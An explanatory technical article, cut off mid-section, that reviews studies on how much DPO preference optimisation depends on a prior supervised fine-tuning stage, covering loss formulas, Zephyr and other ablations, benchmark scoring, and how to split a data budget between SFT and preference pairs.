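# How far preference optimisation depends on supervised fine-tuning, and whether to train in two stages or one

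## What are the two stages, and where does the starting model enter?

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Developers usually pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and only then train on comparisons, most often with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, calls this order common practice but notes that the DPO loss does not strictly require it.

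Two questions remain. The first is how much the result of the preference stage changes if a developer skips SFT, cuts it short, does it badly or carries it too far. The second is whether the two stages should be separate training runs, given that a single loss can combine them. Both answers depend on what carries over from the first stage to the second.

### One prompt, three answers

Given the prompt "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?", a base model, which has only been pretrained, may well answer it. It may also continue with more quiz questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Pretraining optimises a model to continue text like its training data, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, and following a user's instructions is a different task.

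SFT supplies an example answer, say "Chlorophyll breaks down as the days shorten, and yellow pigments show through." Training raises the probability of those words after that prompt. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to $y$ given $x$. Models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $y_t$, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens $y_{<t}$. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The loss, also called the negative log-likelihood (NLL), is larger when the example answer is less probable.

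Pretraining minimises the same quantity on raw text, so SFT changes the data but not the objective. Wang and colleagues also point out that every token in the example counts equally. The word "chlorophyll" gets no more weight than "the". Each SFT record holds one answer, so it contains no information about which other answers to avoid.

A preference pair labels one answer as better than another. The chosen answer might be "The green pigment in the leaf decays and uncovers yellow ones that were there all summer," and the rejected answer "Leaves turn yellow because autumn is the season when trees change colour." Both are fluent and on topic, but only the first explains the colour change. The label is relative. Sebastian Raschka warns that a chosen answer may just be the better of two weak ones.

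### The DPO loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After SFT, the RLHF pipeline trains a reward model, a network that scores answers, on human comparisons. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The best model under the RLHF objective is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by its reward, so a ratio of probabilities can stand in for the reward itself. Their loss is

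$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

averaged over all pairs in the dataset. The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected answer $y_l$ (for "loser"); the index $i$ stands for either. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which stays frozen throughout. Each of the two logarithms, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$, measures how much more probable an answer is now than it was under the reference model. The number $\beta$ (beta) scales the difference between them. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, here the modelled probability that the chosen answer wins the comparison. That last step comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the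 chance of winning depends only on the difference between two rewards.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −35, so the rejected answer is more likely. If training begins from a copy of the reference model, both ratios start at 1, their logarithms are zero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Every other pair in the dataset starts at the same loss. After some training steps, the chosen answer has risen to −38 and the rejected answer has fallen to −43. The log-ratios are now +2 and −8. Multiplying their difference, 10, by beta gives 1, so the loss is about 0.31.

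Suppose instead that the two answers had moved to −45 and −50. The logarithms are then −5 and −15, so the difference is still 10 and the loss 0.31, even though the chosen answer has become less probable than it was at the start. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. The SFT loss on the chosen answer would have risen from 40 to 45.

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model's implied rewards still rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate. A large beta keeps the model close to its reference because a smaller difference between the two logarithms is enough to reduce the loss. To bring the loss down to 0.31, the difference must reach 10 when beta is 0.1, but only 1 when beta is 1.

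### Three roles for the SFT model

The SFT model can enter DPO in three places, which are easy to confuse because the standard recipe uses the same model in all three.

- **Initial weights.** Preference optimisation starts from the SFT model's parameters, and so from whatever it can already do.
- **Frozen reference.** A copy of the SFT model serves as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the point from which the loss measures every change in probability.
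- **Source of the answers.** The SFT model writes the two answers that annotators then compare, which means that the pairs consist of things it actually produces.

Rafailov and colleagues outline a process in which the reference model writes both answers for every prompt and people label them before training begins. They concede that in practice one would rather reuse a public preference dataset than collect a new one. The answers then come from a model other than the reference model, as happened in their own experiments. To train a model that summarises Reddit posts, they started from GPT-J, an open language model, after SFT on human-written summaries, but the preference pairs came from a different SFT model with similar training. For dialogue, they had no SFT model to start from and used the AI company Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations that each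 end in two answers by an unidentified large language model.

Their advice for that situation is to make one by training first on the chosen answers alone:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x, y_w \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

The reference is the model that gives the chosen answers in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ the highest average log-probability. Training it is ordinary SFT with $y_w$ as the example answer. Ideally, the reference would be the model that generated the answer pairs. That model is unavailable, so this training reduces the mismatch between it and the reference used instead.

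Rafailov and colleagues followed this advice with Pythia-2.8B, a small open base model, and then ran DPO on the result. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method in the comparison whose answers improved on the dataset's own chosen answers. The rival methods on dialogue included the base model with two worked examples in its prompt, and Pythia trained only on the chosen answers. The results are good evidence for DPO, but rather thin evidence for the preliminary step because no run applied DPO to Pythia directly.

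In their summarisation experiment, the supervised objective could not replace the preference objective. Further SFT on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve the SFT model. DPO, starting from the same model, won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

Distinguishing these roles matters when interpreting any experiment that skips SFT. If DPO on a base model goes badly, the starting weights may not yet be able to produce a decent answer, the reference model may give the chosen answers almost no probability, or the pairs may look nothing like the model's own writing. A developer can change each of these separately. For example, they can start training from one model and use another as the reference, in which case the log-ratios in the loss no longer start at zero.

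### One run instead of two

Single-stage training puts both goals into one loss. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, write its general form as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_\theta; x, y_w) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\pi_\theta; x, y_w, y_l)$$

The left-hand term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is a loss that compares the chosen answer with the rejected one; ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), for example, compares their odds. The weight $\lambda$ (lambda) multiplies only this comparison. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that some code libraries call this weight "beta", although it is unrelated to the beta in DPO.

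The formula describes a different procedure from running the two stages in sequence. When the stages are separate, the SFT loss stops once preference optimisation begins, and SFT then affects training only through the weights it produced and the pull towards the reference model. A merged run applies both losses at every step. The preference loss therefore acts from the start, on a model that has not yet learned to answer, and the SFT loss continues to the end, when it can offset the fall in the chosen answer's probability that the DPO loss alone permits.

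One-stage training also changes the three roles. Training starts from the base model's weights. There is no finished SFT model to freeze as a reference, and the general form doesn't need one. The answers in the preference pairs have to come from somewhere else.

Two stages also give a developer more to adjust. SFT can use its own dataset. In their main experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat, which has about 208,000 dialogues, and took their preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The SFT part of the single-stage loss, as written above, uses only the chosen answers from the preference pairs. Each stage can also have its own learning rate. When they compared the two designs, using UltraFeedback throughout, they ran SFT at $6 \times 10^{-6}$ and searched between $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for the preference stage. Their merged runs from the base model used a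 single rate, between $6 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1 \times 10^{-5}$. A difference in results between one stage and two can therefore easily come from the data or learning rates rather than the number of stages.

The usual argument for merging the stages is that the second can damage what the model learned in the first. Wang and colleagues write that merged methods are meant to avoid this loss of earlier abilities, known as catastrophic forgetting.

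### How researchers score the results

Much of the evidence on both questions comes from four benchmarks, and in three of them another language model does the marking.

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. GPT-4 grades each turn out of 10, and a model's score is the average of the 160 grades. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark and compared GPT-4's judgements with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

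In the same paper, SFT on about 3,000 high-quality conversations raised such a score from 2.74 to 5.95 for the base model LLaMA-7B. The model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely moved (from 35.2 to 37.3). Zheng and colleagues interpret this as the model quickly learning a style that GPT-4 prefers. Much of a gain on this type of benchmark may therefore come from the style of the answers.

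AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the model being tested and to a fixed baseline model, and reports how often a judge model picks the tested model's answer. Version 1 used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline. Version 2 uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the default judge, as *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) describes. Percentages from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

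Version 2 also introduced the length-controlled win rate, because judges tend to favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how difficult the instruction is, and how the two answers differ in length. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. When one version of GPT-4 was prompted for brief or detailed answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. However, *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* cautions that the corrected score may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's output.

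ArenaHard (Arena-Hard-Auto) is a set of difficult prompts that real users typed into Chatbot Arena. Version 0.1 has 500 prompts, according to *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO. A judge model again compares each answer with a baseline's. ArenaHard's developers report 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024).

GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics word problems with short final answers that a program can check, so it needs no judge. This is an advantage because a model judge can accept wrong solutions. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong solution in 14 of 20 trials with their default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when they gave it a reference solution.

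## What happens when DPO skips supervised fine-tuning?

DPO applied directly to a base model produces a much weaker chat assistant than SFT alone does. Two teams found this with Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice tests, however, skipping SFT has done little harm, and scores on several of them rose.

### The Zephyr ablation

The best-known evidence is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a pipeline to see what each contributes. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B in four ways. For SFT they used about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models, rated by GPT-4. They used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.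 Each stage was a single pass through its data.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT alone | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-ranked answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

The AlpacaEval figures come from version 1 of the benchmark.

The run with a second round of SFT controls for the extra data used in DPO. A model that goes through SFT and then DPO has trained on UltraFeedback's prompts and top-ranked answers, and those alone might explain why it beats SFT on UltraChat. So Tunstall and colleagues gave another model a second round of SFT on the same prompts and top-ranked answers, without the rejected answers, and its scores fell. The MT-Bench gain from 6.64 to 7.00 therefore seems to come from the comparisons between preferred and rejected answers. The control isn't perfect, because their SFT runs used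 a peak learning rate 40 times that of their DPO runs, and a second pass at that rate could itself harm the model. On AlpacaEval, DPO's gain over SFT is 0.42 points, well within the standard error of about 1.2.

DPO alone did badly on both benchmarks, but Tunstall and colleagues overstate the result when they write that without SFT the models are "not able to learn at all from feedback". Their table lists no score for Mistral before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much DPO changed its performance. The DPO-only model also beat StableLM-Tuned-α, a 7B chat model trained with SFT, which scored 2.75 on MT-Bench.

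Their sample outputs suggest a narrower failure. One MT-Bench question asks what position a runner holds after overtaking the person in second place. The DPO-only model answered correctly, in exactly the same words as the model trained with both SFT and DPO. But instead of stopping there, it repeatedly printed the markers that open the system's, user's and assistant's turns. Tunstall and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to learn the chat template, the fixed layout of markers that separates one speaker's turn from the next.

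The DPO loss plausibly explains this. Chosen and rejected answers both end where an answer should end, so training raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token in one and lowers it in the other, and much of the effect cancels. SFT, by contrast, raises that probability in every example.

Llama models failed in a similar way when they went through DPO without SFT. They tended to ramble and invent entire conversations, according to Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*, which summarises the paper on KTO, a rival to DPO. SFT does not always prevent this. The paper itself, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), includes one answer from a model trained with SFT and then DPO that also makes up several turns of dialogue.

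### Four preference losses from the same base model

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) repeated the comparison with DPO and three other preference losses, also using Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback. The runs with SFT started from a public version of Mistral that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat. The table gives each score with SFT, then without it.

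| Loss | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.75 / 4.92 | 30.6 / 36.0 | 59.9 / 63.1 | 44.8 / 51.2 |
| IPO | 6.18 / 3.11 | 31.3 / 19.9 | 59.9 / 62.4 | 41.4 / 52.3 |
| KTO | 6.65 / 6.10 | 34.7 / 42.2 | 59.5 / 62.3 | 45.9 / 53.0 |
| CPO | 6.40 / 6.06 | 27.9 / 34.2 | 59.1 / 62.6 | 45.1 / 50.0 |

Without SFT, DPO's MT-Bench score fell by 1.83 points to 4.92, close to the 4.76 that Tunstall and colleagues measured. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) lost more than 3 points. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) and CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) lost about half a point or less.

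KTO doesn't need pairs. Each training example is a single answer with a label, desirable or undesirable, and a preference pair can supply one of each. The method takes its name from two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the loss, which in slightly different notation is

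$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[a_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} a_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ a_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \Delta)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. A developer can set different weights for desirable examples ($a_D$) and undesirable ones ($a_U$), and $a_y$ is whichever weight applies to the example. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model, averaged over prompts.

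DPO's loss depends on the chosen answer's log-ratio only relative to the rejected answer's, whereas KTO compares each answer's log-ratio with $z_0$. In the two cases from the earlier DPO example, with beta at 0.1, both weights at 1 and $z_0$ held at zero for simplicity, every answer starts with a KTO loss of 0.5. The chosen answer's loss falls to 0.45 if its log-ratio rises to +2, but climbs to 0.62 if its log-ratio drops to −5, even when the rejected answer's log-ratio has dropped further. DPO's loss was 0.31 in both cases.

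KTO keeps some of SFT's tendency to raise the probability of good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO trained on desirable answers alone gives results similar to SFT when beta is small. CPO includes the SFT loss as a negative log-likelihood term on the chosen answer. IPO trains the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, so, like DPO, it has no separate term for the chosen answer.

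On MT-Bench, the two losses that directly favour more probable chosen answers nearly made up for the missing SFT stage, and the two that depend only on the difference between chosen and rejected answers didn't. The form of the loss may explain this, but that explanation is after the fact, and the methods differ in other ways too (CPO also drops the reference model). The Llama results fit the same explanation, though. According to Argilla's summary, KTO alone matched SFT followed by DPO, and beat DPO alone.

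### Where skipping SFT did not hurt

Outside chat, by contrast, skipping SFT mostly raised scores. All four methods did better on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions. They also did better on two question-answering sets, OpenBookQA and BoolQ, and on the average of seven reasoning tests. DPO's reasoning average, for example, was 70.6 without SFT and 68.3 with it. The one large exception was IPO's 11-point loss on GSM8K, where DPO, KTO and CPO gained between 5 and 8 points.

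Most of these tests don't require the model to hold a conversation. MMLU, TruthfulQA and the question-answering sets offer fixed options, and a program checks which one the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that fails to end its responses loses no marks. GSM8K does require a written solution, but Saeidi and colleagues put five solved problems in each prompt, which show the model what an answer should look like.

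The simplest explanation for the higher scores is that SFT on UltraChat lowered Mistral's accuracy, and the runs that skipped SFT avoided that loss. The scores don't show that DPO taught the base model more facts, and Saeidi and colleagues give no results for Mistral without any fine-tuning. Mistral scored 60.9 on MMLU after SFT alone. All four preference methods scored between 59 and 60 when they started from that model, and above 62 when they started from the base model. The loss of accuracy from SFT is a less convincing explanation for the GSM8K results, because scores without SFT ranged from 19.9 for IPO to 42.2 for KTO, so the choice of preference loss clearly mattered too.

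Saeidi and colleagues also skipped their own SFT stage and ran preference optimisation directly on Mistral-Instruct, which Mistral's developers had already tuned to follow instructions. DPO scored 7.51 on MT-Bench. IPO scored 7.60, the highest of the group, compared with 3.11 when it started from the base model. SFT on UltraChat, also starting from Mistral-Instruct, scored 7.47. A developer who omits SFT with a model like this is relying on someone else's instruction tuning, unlike one who starts with a base model.

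### Dynamic programming problems

The same caution applies to a newer result in favour of SFT. In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on dynamic programming, a mathematical method for planning a sequence of decisions. A typical problem describes a warehouse with uncertain demand, and the model has to find the lowest expected cost that any ordering policy can achieve. To do this, it must formulate the problem mathematically and write code that computes the answer. The test set has 132 textbook problems.

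Their starting model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, already follows instructions, so even the DPO-only run built on some fine-tuning. Before further training, the model solved 12 problems (9.1%). DPO alone roughly doubled that to 25 (18.9%), still well below the 45 (34.1%) solved after SFT alone. SFT followed by DPO reached 53 (40.2%), and the eight problems that DPO added were all among the 90 easier ones.

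Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also did worse without SFT, reaching 23.5% alone and 58.3% after SFT. In this reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from their relative scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a 7B model may be unable to discover good solutions by itself. This explanation makes sense for GRPO, which learns only from what the model writes during training, but it fits DPO less well because the DPO pairs contained correct solutions from the start.

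Zhou and colleagues built those pairs by sampling answers from the model that had already been through SFT, running the code in each one, and pairing correct answers with incorrect ones. The SFT-then-DPO run therefore trained on samples from its own starting model, while the DPO-only run trained on samples from a different model. Even the run that skipped SFT needed an SFT model to produce its data.

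### Paraphrase detection with GPT-2

By contrast, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) tested a much smaller model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, on deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. DPO alone reached 89.46% accuracy on the development set, and SFT alone reached 89.87%. Because they ran each method only once, Feng and Yang don't treat the gap as statistically significant.

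Taken at face value, this is a clear case of DPO doing without SFT. But the DPO loss they print is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x))\big)$$

and it has no reference model, unlike the loss that Rafailov and colleagues published. (The formula in Zhou and colleagues' paper omits the reference model as well.)

For this task the omission matters a great deal. Feng and Yang's model doesn't write an answer. A small added layer gives one score to each of two labels, $s_w$ for the correct label and $s_l$ for the incorrect one, and the scores determine the labels' probabilities. When two probabilities must sum to one, the SFT loss is

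$$-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) = -\log \frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

The difference between the two log-probabilities in their DPO loss is also $s_w - s_l$, so that loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(s_w - s_l))$. With two labels and no reference model, it is identical to the SFT loss when beta is 1. Feng and Yang used a beta of 0.2, which only rescales the scores. Their DPO-only run was in effect SFT with a different scaling, so the accuracies should nearly match, as they do. Feng and Yang suspect that the preference signal "closely resembles the supervised signal" here.

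### Which tasks need the SFT stage

Preference training is much safer when the set of possible answers is closed. With two labels, any probability that the wrong one loses goes to the right one. Open-ended answers have countless alternatives, and DPO alone does not give the chosen answer priority in gaining the probability that the rejected answer loses. That probability can move to text in neither answer, including a string of repeated turn markers.

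It also matters whether the test shows the model what form its answer should take. MT-Bench requires the model to know already how a chat turn begins and ends. In GSM8K, five solved examples in the prompt show the form, and Mistral trained with DPO alone did better there than Mistral trained with both SFT and DPO.

On dynamic programming problems, Qwen lacked more than the right form of answer. It could already follow instructions but solved fewer than one problem in ten, and preference training has fewer good answers to reinforce when they are that rare in the model's own output. Researchers have also studied this difficulty, called the cold start, on GSM8K.

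### Extra data and borrowed settings

Each of these comparisons changes something else besides removing SFT. In the Zephyr ablation, SFT used 200,000 additional dialogues, so the DPO-only model had much less training data. The imbalance was larger in the dynamic programming runs, where SFT used 113,000 worked examples and DPO drew its pairs from about 8,100 problems. A cleaner design would run SFT on the chosen answers from the preference pairs and then DPO on the same pairs. Tunstall and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their control with extra SFT instead tests whether DPO adds anything after SFT.

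The settings may also have favoured the two-stage models. DPO usually runs at a very low learning rate because it refines a model that can already answer. Rafailov and colleagues used $1 \times 10^{-6}$ by default, and Tunstall and colleagues used a peak of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO, compared with $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT. Saeidi and colleagues trained both the base and SFT models with the same learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a beta of 0.1 and one pass through the data. A base model has more to learn, so a rate that suits an SFT model may be too low for it.

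More updates at that rate didn't help much. Saeidi and colleagues used batches of 8 pairs and Tunstall and colleagues used batches of 32, which works out at roughly 7,900 and 2,000 updates respectively. Their DPO-only models scored 4.92 and 4.76.

KTO and CPO are the better check. Trained from the same base model, with the same preference data, learning rate and single pass, they scored 6.10 and 6.06 on MT-Bench. So UltraFeedback alone can teach Mistral to chat reasonably well, and the learning rate wasn't too low for every method. Missing data or conservative settings are therefore unlikely to explain all of DPO's poor result. They could still explain part of it, since DPO may need different settings from KTO, and neither team reports searching for DPO settings that suit a base model.

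## How much supervised fine-tuning does DPO need?

DPO usually needs only a small amount of SFT. On school-level mathematics, training on 1,000 example answers before 9,000 preference pairs fixed most of the problems that occur when DPO starts from a base model. In general chat, SFT on about 20,000 dialogues worked nearly as well as SFT on 200,000. But with fewer than about 1,000 training examples in total, SFT alone gives the best result.

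### Splitting a fixed budget

Several comparisons in the previous section gave the SFT models far more data than the models trained with DPO alone. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, avoided this by fixing the total number of examples. With a budget of 10,000, for instance, an SFT share of 25% means 2,500 example answers followed by 7,500 preference pairs. They tested shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% on budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, in over 1,000 training runs. Their main models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and they also trained models as small as 1 billion parameters.

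Each run trained and tested a model on one of four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, following precise instructions, or solving GSM8K problems. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers against reference answers, while the other two tasks were scored on accuracy. The two training stages had no prompts in common, because sharing prompts had given worse results in early experiments.

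Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best, plausibly because example answers show the model exactly what to write. As the budget grew, the best mixtures contained more preference data, often three pairs for every example answer. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, training on 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share worked as well as training on 20,000 with a 75% share. KTO produced similar curves to DPO.

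This trend towards preference data did not extend to dropping SFT altogether. Applying DPO directly to the base model brought little or no improvement on any task for smaller models. Larger models eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but made only modest progress in maths. Preference data also helped least in maths, where even the best mixture was only modestly better than pure SFT.

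Training on a small dataset can also make a model worse. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, ran SFT on the chosen answers of a preference dataset and then DPO on the same pairs. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B's summaries won 41% of comparisons with reference summaries. After training on 230 human-labelled pairs, they won 20%, and the model needed about 6,000 pairs to get back to its starting level. With 12,000 pairs it reached 53%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damages a skill the base model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo-3-7B could barely summarise at the start and showed no such dip. Every run used both SFT and DPO, so it isn't clear which caused the damage.

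### How precise is the best share?

A single figure such as 25% suggests a sharper optimum than the data support. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, used the same four tasks and the same five shares, but looked for every share that does nearly as well as the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \Big\{\, s \in [0,1] \;:\; P(s) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{s'} P(s') \,\Big\}$$

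Here $s$ is the SFT share, $P(s)$ is the model's score at that share, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the best share gives 60% accuracy and the tolerance is 10%, any share that gives at least 54% counts as near-optimal. At that tolerance, the near-optimal shares for most tasks covered 55 to 75% of the whole range from no SFT to pure SFT.

Ten per cent is a generous tolerance, however, because six points of accuracy is more than DPO gains over SFT in many published comparisons. The grid is also coarse. A check with nine shares on maths and summarisation gave similar results, but the smallest share above zero was still 12.5%, so the sweep doesn't show whether 1% or 5% would be enough.

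Wang, Verma and colleagues excluded budgets under 5,000 examples from their analysis of model size because scores at those budgets were noisy and sometimes fell as the data grew. The threshold of 1,000 examples, below which Raghavendra and colleagues found pure SFT best, is therefore a rough guide.

They also propose a way to choose the share that relies on the near-optimal range being wide. A developer tries the five shares on the smallest model in a family, at the full budget, and then trains the large model with the share in the middle of that range. In their existing runs with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the share chosen this way brought the larger model within 5% of its best score in 94.3% of cases.

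Both studies are limited by model size, since neither trained a 70B model. Raghavendra and colleagues stayed below 10 billion parameters, and the follow-up reached 14 billion. The follow-up found that the near-optimal range generally widened with model size, partly because larger models scored higher and 10% of a higher score is a larger allowance.

Both teams also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This makes a thousand runs practical, but it may affect how SFT and DPO compare. After three passes through the data in Feng and Yang's GPT-2 experiments, SFT of all the weights reached 89.2% accuracy on paraphrase detection, while SFT with the best LoRA setting reached 86.3%. If LoRA reduces the gains from SFT more than those from DPO, these budget curves understate the benefit of SFT. GPT-2 is far smaller than an 8B model,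 so the gap may be different at that size.

### The cold start on GSM8K

To find out how little SFT is enough, Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples and cut the SFT share to 10% (1,000 example answers), 1% (100) and zero. They used preference pairs for the rest, training with either DPO or KTO. They report that using even a small share of the examples for SFT, under 10%, improved performance on GSM8K by 15–20%. The gain on instruction following was more gradual.

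They then checked 50 randomly chosen GSM8K answers by hand for a correct final number, any step-by-step reasoning, and the exact layout described in the system message, a standing instruction at the top of the prompt. The layout was numbered steps with the result alone on the last line. The base model often replied with a word or a phrase instead. DPO without SFT produced more answers with several steps, but it didn't teach the layout or improve accuracy much. With a 10% SFT share, the model followed the layout and solved far more problems.

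In one of their sample questions, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200, with no working. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it wrote numbered lines and introduced an unknown, then kept repeating the same line about the total cost. After SFT on 1,000 examples, it laid out the solution properly and correctly found that the heels cost $99, but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After SFT followed by DPO, it gave the correct answer.

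A single question is weak evidence, but the average lengths of the 50 answers are consistent with that result. The base model averaged 289 characters per answer. The model trained with DPO alone averaged 568, and much of the extra text was rambling. The model trained with SFT and then DPO averaged 446, close to the training data's average of 457.

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the cold start to the way DPO discourages a model from moving far from its reference. When DPO starts from a base model, that model is also the reference, and it rarely solves problems step by step. Learning to do so would therefore take the model far from its reference. A little SFT beforehand provides a reference that already writes in steps.

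They tested this by lowering beta from 0.1, which weakens the pull. Maths accuracy rose slightly with both 1,000 and 10,000 preference pairs. The rise supports their explanation, but its small size suggests that the pull is only part of the problem.

The source of the preference pairs may also be part of the explanation, because they came from a Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint that had already been through SFT on 1,000 maths answers. The checkpoint generated several solutions to each problem, and GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 5 for correctness and layout. The run without SFT therefore still relied on an SFT model for its preference data, as in the dynamic programming study.

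This could have hurt the base model in two ways. A checkpoint that has already learned the layout will often use it in both answers of a pair, so much of DPO's training signal for the layout cancels, as it does for the end-of-sequence token. The pairs also suited the SFT model better than the base model. With a 10% share, DPO began from Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on 1,000 maths answers, and the checkpoint that generated the pairs was made in almost exactly the same way. The base model had to learn from text quite unlike its own. Some of the 15–20% gain may therefore come from the match between the pairs and the starting model rather than from SFT itself.

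The prompt used for GSM8K also matters. Mistral did better without SFT before DPO when each prompt included five solved problems, whereas the prompt here only described the layout. The two experiments also differ in model and data, but together they suggest that examples in the prompt can provide much of the benefit of a small SFT stage.

### A tenth of UltraChat

For general chat, the best evidence on SFT volume comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1, 3, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 dialogues). They then ran eight preference methods on UltraFeedback's 61,135 pairs, starting from each of the seven SFT models and from the base model. Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), normally combine SFT and preference optimisation in one stage, but here they ran after SFT like the rest.

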